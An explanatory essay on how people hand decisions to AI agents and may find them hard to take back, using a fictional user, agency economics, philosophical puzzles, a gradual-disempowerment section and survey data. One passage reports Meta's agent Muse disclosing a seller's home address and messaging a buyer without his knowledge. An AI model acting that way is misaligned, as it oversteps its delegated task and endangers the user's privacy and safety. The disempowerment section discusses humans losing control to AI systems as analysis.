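# Handing decisions to AI agents one at a time, and why people may not take them back

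## What it means to delegate a decision and to take it back

AI agents are AI systems that can take actions, such as sending messages or spending money, as well as give answers. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025, and it could order groceries and book flights through a web browser. According to Newsroom America, Google began giving its Gemini assistant a "Task mode" in November 2026 that phones businesses, analyses utility bills and completes purchases under a spending cap. People who use such agents save time and trouble, but they also stop making some decisions they used to make. Some researchers suspect that handing over one decision leads people to hand over another, each for a good reason, and that they then find it hard to go back.

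Ruth, a fictional user, at first lets her agent order only the groceries. It does this well, so she lets it keep her calendar. A year later it is moving her savings between accounts and funds. When she needs a doctor, it picks one and books the visit. Eventually it answers her friends, accepting some invitations and declining others. Some of this delegation is already ordinary. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) described agents that reserve dinners, plan trips and organise inboxes, and *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (ABC News, 2026) discussed the use of chatbots for personal messages.

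### Principal, agent and delegation

Ruth is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent decides or acts. The term comes from law and economics. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) starts from the standard American statement of agency law, under which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and subject to her control. Software does not fit this definition well, because both parties must be persons who consent. Kolt uses the framework anyway because AI agents raise the same problems as human agents do. The agent often has information that the principal lacks, and it has to use discretion.

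Delegation means letting another party make a decision that one could make oneself, even if badly. This excludes only decisions that were never Ruth's to make, such as the price of milk. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation is more than dividing a job into parts, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. An AI agent decides something when its output settles which of several options happens. Using the word "decide" this way implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind or intentions.

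Carrying out a decision differs from making it. An agent carries out Ruth's decision if she writes "two litres of whole milk, the usual brand", but it decides what the household eats if she writes "get what we need this week for under $120". Tomašev and colleagues make much the same distinction between "atomic execution", where the agent follows a strict specification, and "open-ended delegation", where it may set sub-goals of its own. The distinction is blurry in practice because, as Kolt points out from the legal commentary, even a detailed instruction leaves the agent to work out what to do at the moment of acting.

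In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, put Meta's agent Muse in charge of selling a used keyboard online so that he wouldn't have to bargain. According to Grantham-Philips, Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged the buyer that Robb was there. Robb knew about none of this. He had meant to delegate the bargaining, but he had also let Muse decide who would learn his address.

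A one-off delegation, such as a single sale, ends when the task is done, but Ruth's arrangements are standing ones. "Book me a dentist on Tuesday" is over by Tuesday, whereas "keep my calendar" covers every invitation from now on, including kinds she has not thought of. A spending cap limits how much a standing arrangement can cost her, but she can't predict from it what the agent will choose below the cap.

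### From advice to full discretion

There are several steps between an agent that only advises and one that acts entirely alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. An agent could handle Ruth's savings at any of them.

| Level and user's role | What the user can still do | Ruth's savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans and decides everything; the agent helps on request | Ruth chooses a fund; the agent summarises the fee sheets |
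| 2, collaborator | Edits the shared plan and can take over the agent's work at any time | The agent compares funds; Ruth chooses, or does the comparison herself |
| 3, consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent draws up the plan and asks how much risk she wants |
| 4, approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent picks the fund; Ruth presses "approve" |
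| 5, observer | Reads the log and has an emergency off-switch | The agent moves the money; Ruth can look at what it did |

At level 1, the agent advises Ruth. By level 4, it makes the decision, and level 3 mixes the two. Feng and colleagues insist that the level is a design choice that is separate from the agent's capability, since a developer can require even a very able agent to consult its user before every step. Ruth therefore need not become more passive as agents improve. They worry, though, that users who approve an agent's actions stop paying attention and approve whatever comes up.

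Some products on the market operate at more than one level, so a person can move up the scale without choosing to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 agents available at the end of 2025, using public documentation rather than tests. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Perplexity's Comet browser had no documented way for users to step in during a task. ChatGPT's single interface ranged from answering plain questions at level 1 to taking actions on websites at level 4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not foresee which request will set off a real action.

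### Formal and real authority

At level 4 Ruth still has the final say, but she may not have much control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and uses a model to show how someone can have one without the other.

In the model a principal and an agent look for a project. With some effort the principal learns enough to judge the options, with probability *E*. The agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite and gets its full benefit, *B*. If only the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal, because a blind choice of her own could easily turn out worse. On average the proposal is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to her, where *α* measures how well the two parties' aims agree. Her expected payoff is

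*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority. Ruth could refuse the proposal, but she has no good grounds on which to do so.

The formula also gives the amount of checking that is worth Ruth's while. Checking raises the probability that she is informed, and each small increase gains her (1 − *αe*)*B* times its size. She should keep checking until the extra effort outweighs the gain. If relying on the agent gets her 60 per cent of the best result, *αe* is 0.6 and informing herself is worth 0.4*B*. If the agent improves until *αe* is 0.95, informing herself is worth 0.05*B*, an eighth as much. A better agent gives Ruth less reason to stay informed, so real authority can pass to it even if she is neither lazy nor careless and every permission on her account stays the same.

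Overload has a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who oversees too many activities has little time for each and endorses proposals she would have rejected had she known more. Ruth is in that position, with requests coming in about groceries, her calendar, savings, doctors and friends. Her agent can also shape a choice before she sees it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that select which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs. If forty cardiologists practise nearby and the agent shows Ruth three, she chooses among those three after the agent has rejected the other thirty-seven.

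The model applies only partly to AI agents. Much of it concerns motivation. A human subordinate puts in more effort when the boss is unlikely to overrule him, because he wants his favourite project to go through. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggested that this could matter for AI systems that act strategically. Kolt, however, finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue interests of their own. The part of the model about information applies as long as the agent knows more than Ruth about the choice and its proposals are good enough to accept.

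An ignorant principal is not always helpless either. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options would do her real harm, and the agent can supply evidence she can verify, she can withhold her signature until the agent has ruled that option out. Ruth, for example, can insist on seeing the fee and the penalty for early withdrawal even if she understands nothing about funds.

### Taking a decision back

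Ruth takes back a decision when she resumes making it herself in future cases, with both formal and real authority. She has to know enough to choose, and her choice has to take effect. If she logs in every month and moves the money exactly as the agent suggests, she is carrying out the transfers, but the agent is still making the decision.

She can take back decisions in only part of a field, such as her pension but not her current account. She can also take them back partially by moving from approver to collaborator, provided she actually starts choosing again.

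Pausing an agent is different from taking the decision back. If Ruth switches off her savings agent and does nothing more, the money stays where it was and nobody is deciding about it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. Four others had no documented way, even though they ran on their own. These numbers matter for safety, but they don't measure whether a user who stopped an agent could then do its job.

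Overruling the agent once also doesn't amount to taking the decision back. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can reverse the result but loses something by doing so. A sensible principal therefore steps in only when the loss from a poor choice is larger than the loss from reversing it. If Ruth cancels one bad fund purchase in three years, she may have been watching closely the whole time or she may have stopped looking, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

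Tomašev and colleagues want anyone who delegates to be able to switch agents, even in the middle of a task, which is a useful protection against a bad agent. But if Ruth moves her calendar from Google's agent to Meta's, or to a human secretary, she decides no more than she did before. Frequent switching between competing products is therefore not evidence that people take decisions back.

Reversing an action is different from reversing a delegation. Tomašev and colleagues call a task reversible if its effects can be undone, which is true of drafting an email but not of completing a trade. Ruth could return all the groceries and still have lost the skill of planning a week's meals. She could also regret an irreversible share sale and easily handle the next one herself.

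### The delegation ratchet

A delegation ratchet is a process in which each handover makes further handovers more likely or makes it harder to take decisions back. Either effect can occur without the other. Handing over the groceries might make Ruth more willing to hand over her calendar, while leaving her able to take both back tomorrow. Or she might hand over only her savings, but find it harder to manage them without an agent each year she uses one. In both cases, the process is a ratchet only if the handover itself is a cause of the effect.

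The closest published idea is the "Delegation Feedback Loop" in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which hypothesizes three steps: more capable AI lowers the threshold for delegating, delegating reduces practice, and the resulting loss of ability leads people to delegate more tasks. Only the last two steps form a ratchet, since the first has an outside cause. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a similar idea in equations where skill and delegation affect each other, so where a person ends up depends on where she began. Both accounts rely on changes in skill, but a ratchet could also come from what the agent has learned about Ruth, or from the closing of the telephone lines she once used.

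Ordinary adoption can look just like a ratchet for years. As agents get cheaper and better, Ruth hands over more decisions. One could tell the difference if the agents got worse again, because in ordinary adoption Ruth would then take decisions back with no more effort than it would have taken at the start.

Dependence is a state, and a ratchet is one process that can produce it. Finding that someone is dependent doesn't show how they became so. A man who never learned to drive, for example, may depend on taxis from his first day in town and be no more dependent ten years later.

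Voluntary permanent surrender differs from a ratchet because the person deliberately makes it hard to take back control, and does so in one step, as when she puts her savings into a trust that she cannot revoke. In a ratchet, the difficulty builds up as a side effect of handovers she made for other reasons.

The owner of a garden centre is a useful test case, because he delegates a great deal and is right to. He has employed the same good accountant for twenty years. She does the books, the payroll and the tax, and tells him when he can afford a new van, and he signs what she gives him. By Aghion and Tirole's measure, she has real authority over most of his finances. He can also trust her, which in their model is a reason to delegate.

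This is not necessarily a ratchet. He could never do a tax return, so he has lost no skill. She keeps the books in a standard form, and learning to run them would take him about as much work now as it would have in the second year. He gave her the payroll when he first hired staff, and he would have given it to someone anyway.

Delegation counts as a ratchet only if it changes the principal's situation enough to affect what he does, either by keeping him in an arrangement he would otherwise end or by leading him to hand over more. Any long delegation makes the decision at least slightly harder to take back. After twenty years, for example, he has surely forgotten which suppliers give credit. If the definition counted changes that small, all long employment would be a ratchet. How big the change must be will vary from case to case, and reasonable people may disagree about the borderline.

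Now suppose the accountant keeps half of the information about the business in her head, and more of it each year. She is just as good and he is just as pleased with her, but this time he is in a ratchet. The two garden centres look the same on any given afternoon. Telling them apart requires knowing how hard it would have been for him to take the books back at the start, how hard it would be now, and how much of the difference came from handing the books over.

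## How reasonable steps could add up to deciding nothing

Ruth would probably have refused her present arrangement if someone had offered it to her all at once. But she accepted it in five parts over a few years, because each part saved her trouble. *Dynamic Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

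The argument that delegation can work this way has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each handover is worthwhile when Ruth judges it alone.
2. Each handover changes the terms of her later choices.
3. Taking a decision back costs more than handing it over did.
4. No handover is an obvious place to stop.
5. So Ruth can reach a state that she would not have chosen at the start.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, since an agent that books the dentist spares Ruth a phone call. Premise 2 covers both handing over more decisions and taking them back. Once the agent keeps her calendar, it has the guest list for dinner, so it can shop better than before. If Ruth later wants to do the shopping herself, she has to ask the agent who is coming. Her savings illustrate premise 3. Handing them over took a few taps, but to take them back she would have to find out what she owns and why. The conclusion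 is only that she *can* end up in a situation she wouldn't have chosen. She might equally stop after the groceries, or never want anything back.

### A worked example

Suppose each handover saves Ruth $300 worth of time and adds $100 to the cost of taking back any domain, including those she handed over earlier. After handing over her groceries, calendar and savings, she has gained $900, and taking back any one of them costs $300. After handing over doctors and friends as well, she has gained $1,500, and taking back any one of the five costs $500.

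Then she retires, has time to read about funds, and wants to manage her savings again. Doing so is worth 4 to her, after subtracting the convenience she would lose. After three handovers she would have to give up 3 to get her savings back, so she takes them back. After five she would have to give up 5, so she leaves them with the agent. Her desire for control and the agent's skill with money are the same in both cases. The only difference is that in the second case she has also let the agent pick her doctors and answer her friends.

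She is stuck, but she isn't necessarily worse off. With five handovers, she has gained 15 and goes without something worth 4, which leaves 11. With three, she would have gained 9 and lost 3, which leaves 6. The result is different if she wants back everything she has handed over.

| Handovers | Total gain | Cost of taking back one domain | Does she take them back? | Final balance if she wants them all back |
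|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Yes | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | Yes | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | Makes no difference | 12 − 16 = −4 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | No | 15 − 20 = −5 |

Her balance would be 0 if she had never used an agent, and each domain that she wants back but leaves with the agent counts as a loss of 4. After five handovers she is worse off than if she had never started, but she still takes nothing back, because the loss from taking back each domain would exceed the gain by 1.

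The table assumes that the cost stays at 5 once she starts taking things back. It might instead fall by 1 each time, if relearning one job helped her with the next. Taking back all five would then cost 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 and be worth 20, so she ought to do it. But the first would still cost 5 and be worth 4, so someone who decides one step at a time would never begin.

This argument depends on each handover making the others harder to reverse, which is plausible if a single agent coordinates everything. If Ruth used five unconnected agents, the difficulty of taking back any one domain might stay at 1, and she could act on a wish worth 4 whenever she had it.

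### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn wrote about a similar problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger train line to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, air or bus when they could. The line didn't earn enough, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

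Travellers had only chosen how to make each trip, and nobody had asked them whether Ithaca should have a train. Kahn pointed out that anyone who picks one option over another makes the other slightly more likely to disappear, while assuming that it will still be there next time. This supports premise 2 because it shows how a choice can change later options without the chooser intending or noticing it.

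The railway is a better model for a group than for one person, though. No single traveller could have saved the line by taking the train more often, but Ruth can keep up her knowledge of her own savings without anyone's help. Kahn's evidence that the closure was a mistake is also weak. His test was whether people would have pledged more each year to keep the trains than they spent on tickets, and he relied on introspection to conclude that he would have. Some of the commuters who were dismayed by the closure might not have pledged anything.

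### Quinn's self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), which the philosopher Warren Quinn first published in 1990, involves only one person. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out different settings, and then he either stays where he was or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He may never move down. Each step seems to bring him money without adding to his pain, but near the top he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

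Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples, which include one more bite of food and the link between "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives".

His puzzle is the best support for premise 4. The man should clearly take some of the money and stop before the pain gets bad, but nothing makes setting 212 a better place to stop than 213. Quinn's advice was to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it unless he learns something new. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains the mistake only of someone who made a plan. A man who trusted himself to stop in time breaks no resolution by going all the way to 1000, but he has clearly made a mistake somewhere.

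Tenenbaum and Raffman, two philosophers whom White discusses, think the error lies in the series as a whole. They call a reasonably painless life a vague project, meaning that it has no definite moment of completion and requires no particular act. The man can therefore be irrational over the whole series without being irrational at any step. White prefers to say that the man should follow the plan that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one.

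Running one's own life is a vague project too. Ruth can run hers without choosing her own milk or dentist, or making almost any other single decision herself. But if she hands them all to the agent, she is no longer running her life. White's answer gives her a usable test. She can ask what limits would have been sensible on the day she installed the agent, and whether she has gone past them.

Ruth's steps are less alike than the self-torturer's. Letting an agent answer her friends is a noticeably bigger step than letting it buy eggs, and she could easily resolve never to allow it. Premise 4 is therefore doubtful for moves from one domain to another. It is more convincing within a domain, where a grocery cap of $120 becomes $130, or Ruth starts skipping the log on Sundays. Ruth can also go back, with some difficulty, whereas Quinn doesn't allow the self-torturer to. But she is worse off in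 one respect, because she can't try out having delegated for ten years, while the self-torturer can turn the dial to 1000 during any trial period and feel what that setting is like.

### Volokh's slippery slopes

The legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, asked how one decision makes another more likely. By his definition, you are on a slippery slope if a decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he complains that people tend to treat slippery slope arguments as either conclusive or fallacious. He thinks whether such an argument holds depends on the mechanism.

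One of his examples is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Twenty per cent of voters want no cameras. Another 20 per cent, the moderates, want cameras without face recognition or an archive of recordings. The remaining 60 per cent want cameras with both. Three in ten of the people who want cameras think they cost too much. If someone proposes the full system at the start, it gets 42 per cent (seven-tenths of 60) and fails. A proposal for cameras alone also gets 14 per cent from the moderates, so it passes with 56. A few years later the cameras are up, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60 per cent. No one has changed their mind about surveillance, but the moderates have helped bring about the result they most wanted to avoid.

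Ruth's first decision similarly makes the next one easier. Once she has connected her bank account so that the agent can pay for groceries, she can put it in charge of her savings with one tap. Two other kinds of slippery slope that Volokh describes could also easily happen to one person. In one, people ignore each change because it is too small to be worth their attention. In the other, the first decision changes their view of what is acceptable.

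Volokh's reply to the optimist is harder to apply to Ruth. The optimist argues that if we can stop now, we will be able to stop later. "There's a different 'we' involved," Volokh answers, because the voters who decide on B may not agree with those who wanted only A. But Ruth decides on both. If she wants help with groceries and none with savings, nobody can outvote her, and if the easy connection makes her want help with savings too, it has only made something she wants easier to get. Volokh considers slippery slopes unlikely among fully rational voters who have unlimited time and whose preferences fall away steadily on either side of a favourite option. For the slippery slope argument to apply to one person deciding alone, she must either overlook what it would take to go back or later come to want something different.

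### Objections

A foresighted person would consider how hard it would be to take decisions back before she handed any over. This is an objection to premise 1, because a handover that looks worthwhile on its own may not be once Ruth includes its effect on her other options. It also weakens premise 4 by giving her a place to stop. In the worked example, if she knew she would later want everything back, she could see that the first handover leaves her 2 ahead, the second adds nothing and the third loses her 2, so she would stop after one or two.

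But she doesn't know whether she will want everything back. If she puts the chance at one in four, her expected balance rises with every handover, from 2.75 after the first to 10 after the fifth. She would be right to hand over all five, and one time in four she would end up at −5 with no single return worth making. Foresight makes this outcome less common but doesn't eliminate it, because some people will reach it by losing a good bet rather than by making a mistake.

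Ruth is also likely to underestimate how hard it would be to take decisions back, because most of the added difficulty is in domains she isn't thinking about. When she considers letting the agent answer invitations, she asks how well it answers invitations. In the example, that handover also adds 1 to the difficulty of taking back each of the other four domains.

Volokh suggests making first steps safer by blocking the feared later step in advance. Gun owners, for example, can accept registration more calmly if a constitutional right protects them from confiscation. Ruth could likewise forbid her agent to message her friends and then give it her calendar with less worry. But she could undo that rule in seconds, far more easily than anyone can amend a constitution.

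One might also object that Ruth never stops deciding, because she still decides whether to delegate. She can dismiss the agent, replace it or give it new instructions. This objection applies to the phrase "deciding nothing" and, if dismissing the agent is as easy as hiring it was, to premise 3 as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about humanity as a whole in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They write that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

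The objection is right that "deciding nothing" is too strong, because someone who can tell when her agent is serving her badly, and would then dismiss it, still decides something important. But the right to dismiss an agent is what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, and it is of little use to someone who can't judge the agent's work. Ruth has the same right after five handovers as after three, and she still leaves her savings where they are. She can even hand over the decision about what to delegate, by asking the agent which jobs it should take on next.

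Or the end state may be good. Someone who thinks so can accept all four premises and the conclusion, but deny that the conclusion is bad news. People often live happily in places they never planned to move to. If Ruth never wants control back, five handovers leave her with 15 and three with 9, and the difficulty of taking it back does her no harm. The argument gives no reason to doubt this, but it does give her a reason to review the whole arrangement now and then, since she never chose it as a whole. Her contentment would be some evidence that the arrangement is good, though weaker evidence if living with the agent is what made her content.

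Of the four premises, the most important is the one about how hard it is to take decisions back. If it stays easy, Ruth can correct any mistake she makes, however carelessly she delegated. The difficulty could rise slowly, as in the worked example, rise sharply past some threshold, as can happen in models with two stable outcomes, or hardly rise at all. We can't tell which will happen by reasoning about dials and railways.

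### Whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every state in that position.

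Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI systems decide, and states face similar pressure from rivals. Trouble in one part of society can then spread to others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of the profits lobbying against rules that would slow them down. The researchers think this can happen if people and institutions go on "following their local incentives", without anyone planning it or the AI systems seeking power. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous while their influence over the economy shrinks. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy that no longer caters to them.

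This resembles Ruth's story, in which each step makes sense locally and nobody chose the result, but several things change when only one person is delegating. Ruth faces much less competitive pressure. A firm that resists AI may go bankrupt, but if Ruth plans her own meals slowly and badly, she just eats slightly worse. Competition does matter in some cases, such as when she is trying to rent a flat and other people's agents reply to every listing within seconds. She also doesn't need anyone's agreement to change course, while a society has to coordinate millions of people and perhaps several rival states.

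She can also ask a friend or pay an adviser if she finds that she no longer understands her pension. Humanity as a whole would have nobody to ask, so permanent loss of control is a much more serious possibility for a society than for Ruth. On the other hand, her agent has never depended on her work the way a state depends on its taxpayers. The company behind it needs her subscription, but she can keep paying for that long after she has stopped following what the agent does.

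Nobody has tested either version of the argument as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and historical parallels, and they list ways of measuring human influence as future work. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't automatically support the rest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Ruth's case doesn't depend on that assumption, because even if her agent's capabilities stopped improving, it could still learn more about her each year while she forgot how her pension worked.

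Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates as a possible remedy. These would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with competitors too fast for any human. Ruth's agent could be an early version. If her bank uses AI to set its fees, she may well get better terms by letting an agent haggle for her. She would then have more influence over her bank while making fewer of her own decisions about money.

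## Comparative advantage and the spread of delegation

The argument about Ruth started from the premise that each handover is worthwhile when she judges it alone. If some decisions stay worth making herself however good the agent becomes, the handovers will stop without her needing willpower. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from dividing up work even if one of them is better at all of it. This gives Ruth reason to expect that she will keep the decisions where the agent's advantage over her is smallest, but only while the agent's time is scarce.

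### Trips and presents

Suppose the agent plans a trip in 1 minute and picks a present in 2. Ruth needs 60 minutes for a trip and 30 for a present, and her results are just as good. The agent has an absolute advantage in both tasks because it does each one faster.

Comparative advantage depends on what each party gives up by doing a task. The agent could plan two trips in the 2 minutes it spends on a present, while Ruth could plan only half a trip in the 30 minutes she spends on one. Ruth gives up fewer trips for each present, so she has the comparative advantage in presents and the agent has it in trips.

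Say Ruth's subscription includes 4 minutes of the agent's time each month, and this month she needs to plan four trips and pick two presents. If the agent picks the presents, it has no time left and Ruth spends four hours planning the trips. If it plans the trips, she spends one hour picking the presents. Each minute of the agent's time saves her 60 minutes on trips but only 15 on presents, so she should pick the presents herself, even though the agent would do it fifteen times as fast.

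The economist David Ricardo made this argument about countries in 1817. In his example, Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England. It still did better to make wine and buy English cloth, because it had a limited number of workers and those weaving cloth couldn't also be making wine.

### When the agent's time is cheap

Portugal couldn't copy its workers, but a company with enough computing power can run as many copies of an agent as its customers will pay for. Suppose Ruth can buy as many minutes of the agent's time as she wants at a cent each. She can then give it the presents without reducing the time it has for the trips, and all six tasks cost her 8 cents. Keeping the presents herself would be cheaper only if she valued her own time at less than 4 cents an hour.

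More generally, let *h* be the minutes Ruth needs for a task and *a* the minutes the agent needs. Let *w* be what a minute of her time is worth to her and *p* what a minute of the agent's time costs. Cost favours delegating whenever

*p·a* < *w·h*, which is the same as *h/a* > *p/w*

The ratio *h/a* is the agent's speed advantage, which is 60 for trips and 15 for presents. If Ruth values her time at $20 an hour, the price of the agent's time determines which tasks she delegates to it.

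| Price of an agent minute | Trips | Presents |
|---|---|---|
| Under $5 | Agent | Agent |
| $5 to $20 | Agent | Ruth |
| Over $20 | Ruth | Ruth |

Only the middle row shows the division of labour usually associated with comparative advantage. With a fixed monthly allowance, *p* is what the minute would have been worth in its best other use, which is why Ruth kept the presents when she had only 4 minutes. So comparative advantage reserves work for people only while the agent's capacity is limited enough to make its time valuable compared with theirs.

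Agent time could become scarce again, because chips and electricity are finite. If drug companies bid the price up to $8 a minute, the two minutes an agent needs to pick Ruth's presents would cost $16, and she would do better to spend $10 worth of her own time picking them. But if the agent halved its time on both tasks, the price would have to pass $10 a minute before she should keep the presents. A price rise would also be a good test for a delegation ratchet. If Ruth went on paying $16, her original reason for delegating would no longer explain why she does it.

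Even if comparative advantage leaves Ruth some tasks, they may not be the ones she wants to keep. She might end up comparing the prices of bin liners while the agent chooses her doctor, because the principle divides tasks by relative speed, regardless of how much they matter.

### What could still favour Ruth

The calculations so far assume that the agent chooses as well as Ruth does and that using it takes no effort. In practice, she has to explain what she wants and check what the agent picks. If she spends 10 minutes telling it about her sister and another 10 checking the present, she saves 10 minutes instead of 30. Those 10 minutes are worth about $3.30 to her. She should choose the present herself if the agent's choice is likely to be worse by more than $3.30, or if choosing it herself is worth more than that to her.

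Her most obvious advantage is that she knows her own wishes. She could tell the agent some of what she knows, such as her sister's shoe size, but people often leave such details out. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7 per cent of them. In 42 per cent of those cases, the user's request was too vague and the model then misread it. Vague requests alone accounted for another 18.8 per cent.

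This advantage shrinks as agents improve, since an agent that has read ten years of messages between the sisters needs less briefing. It shrinks more slowly for wishes Ruth hasn't formed yet. She may only discover that she wants a quiet holiday by comparing a quiet one with a busy one. A very good agent might predict what she would come to want, but she couldn't confirm the prediction until she had formed the wish.

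Checking an AI's work can take much of the time that delegation saves. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI. Claude estimated an average of 1.4 hours, and that AI cut the time by 80 per cent. These figures leave out any time people spent checking the work after the conversation. The saving on a task of average length is about 67 minutes, so an hour of checking would use up nearly all of it.

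It's less clear that checking will take Ruth less time as agents improve. A more reliable agent needs less checking per decision, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. But better agents also take on bigger jobs, and her retirement plan is harder to check than a shopping list. Some of Anthropic's own engineers worry about becoming less able to supervise Claude. Ruth could have a second agent check the first, which would save her time but leave her relying on both.

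Ruth is no less responsible just because the agent gets better. If the present insults her sister, her sister will blame her, and if the agent botches her tax return, the tax office will write to her. But people can be responsible for decisions they don't make, as the owner of the garden centre is for tax returns he could never have prepared. Responsibility gives Ruth a reason to keep the final say, and perhaps to look closely when the stakes are high, but she can be responsible while having very little real authority. An insurer, or the company behind the agent, could also agree to cover some of her losses.

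Unlike the other three reasons, the value of having decided for herself doesn't depend on any weakness in the agent. Her sister may like the scarf partly because Ruth picked it, and the agent can't supply that however good its taste becomes. Ruth may also just enjoy planning holidays, though if the agent's holidays become much better than hers, she gives up more each time she plans one herself. I expect this reason to last longest of the four, but only for decisions that people care about making, and hardly anyone cares about choosing their own car insurance.

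### What people would keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, came close to asking what holds people back from delegating a task when AI can do it. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The survey asked people to suppose that an AI system could do the whole task, and to say how much of it they would want the AI to do.

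People wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15 per cent of answers, none of it in 16 per cent, and part of it in the rest. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51. Personal finance averaged 2.07, but people disagreed about it, with 17 per cent of answers handing over everything and 18.7 per cent nothing.

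Trust in the agent correlated far more strongly with these answers than a wish to keep busy did. After adjustment for other factors, people with the most trust scored about 1.9 points higher than people with the least. Those who worried most that automation would make life less fulfilling scored only about 0.3 points lower than those who didn't worry at all. If people come to trust agents more as the agents improve, most of the reluctance in this survey could fade. But these are only correlations, and trusting an agent with a task may be nearly the same attitude as wanting it to do the task.

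People who had used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it. A delegation ratchet could explain this pattern, but people may also have tried AI first on the tasks they most wanted to be rid of.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto, although some people may have taken these for granted. The respondents were also keener on AI than most people, with over half using language models at least daily, and they were judging imagined agents.

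The price would not have stopped many of them. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to automate a task. At a cent a minute, that buys 500 minutes of the agent's time, enough for 250 presents.

### What people hand over now

Shao and colleagues at Stanford's SALT Lab looked at behaviour instead, using 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers never read the conversations. Claude labelled each one using the team's questions, and an Anthropic tool gave the team the totals.

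Among conversations with a task, 44 per cent were consequential, meaning that the task affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could cause serious internal disruption. Another 12 per cent were high-stakes, with irreversible effects or major financial, legal or public ones. A third of all conversations had no task, so the two groups together make up about 37 per cent of Claude conversations. That is still a large share, but Anthropic overstated it as over half.

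People who bring a matter to Claude usually keep the lead. In 72 per cent of conversations the person led and Claude assisted, and in 18.2 per cent Claude worked alone or with minimal input. The share of mostly autonomous work was 58.7 per cent for making presentations and 4.9 per cent for personal medical guidance. The effort of checking and explaining can account for this gap more easily than differences in speed, because a bad slide is easy to spot, while patients have to explain symptoms that only they can feel.

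People also took more care as the stakes rose. Conversations grew from 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who accepted Claude's output unchanged fell from 21 to 13 per cent. On the highest-stakes tasks, though, people reworked the output less than on consequential ones and spent more effort understanding it. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens oversight where it matters most, but someone facing a lawsuit may mainly need an explanation.

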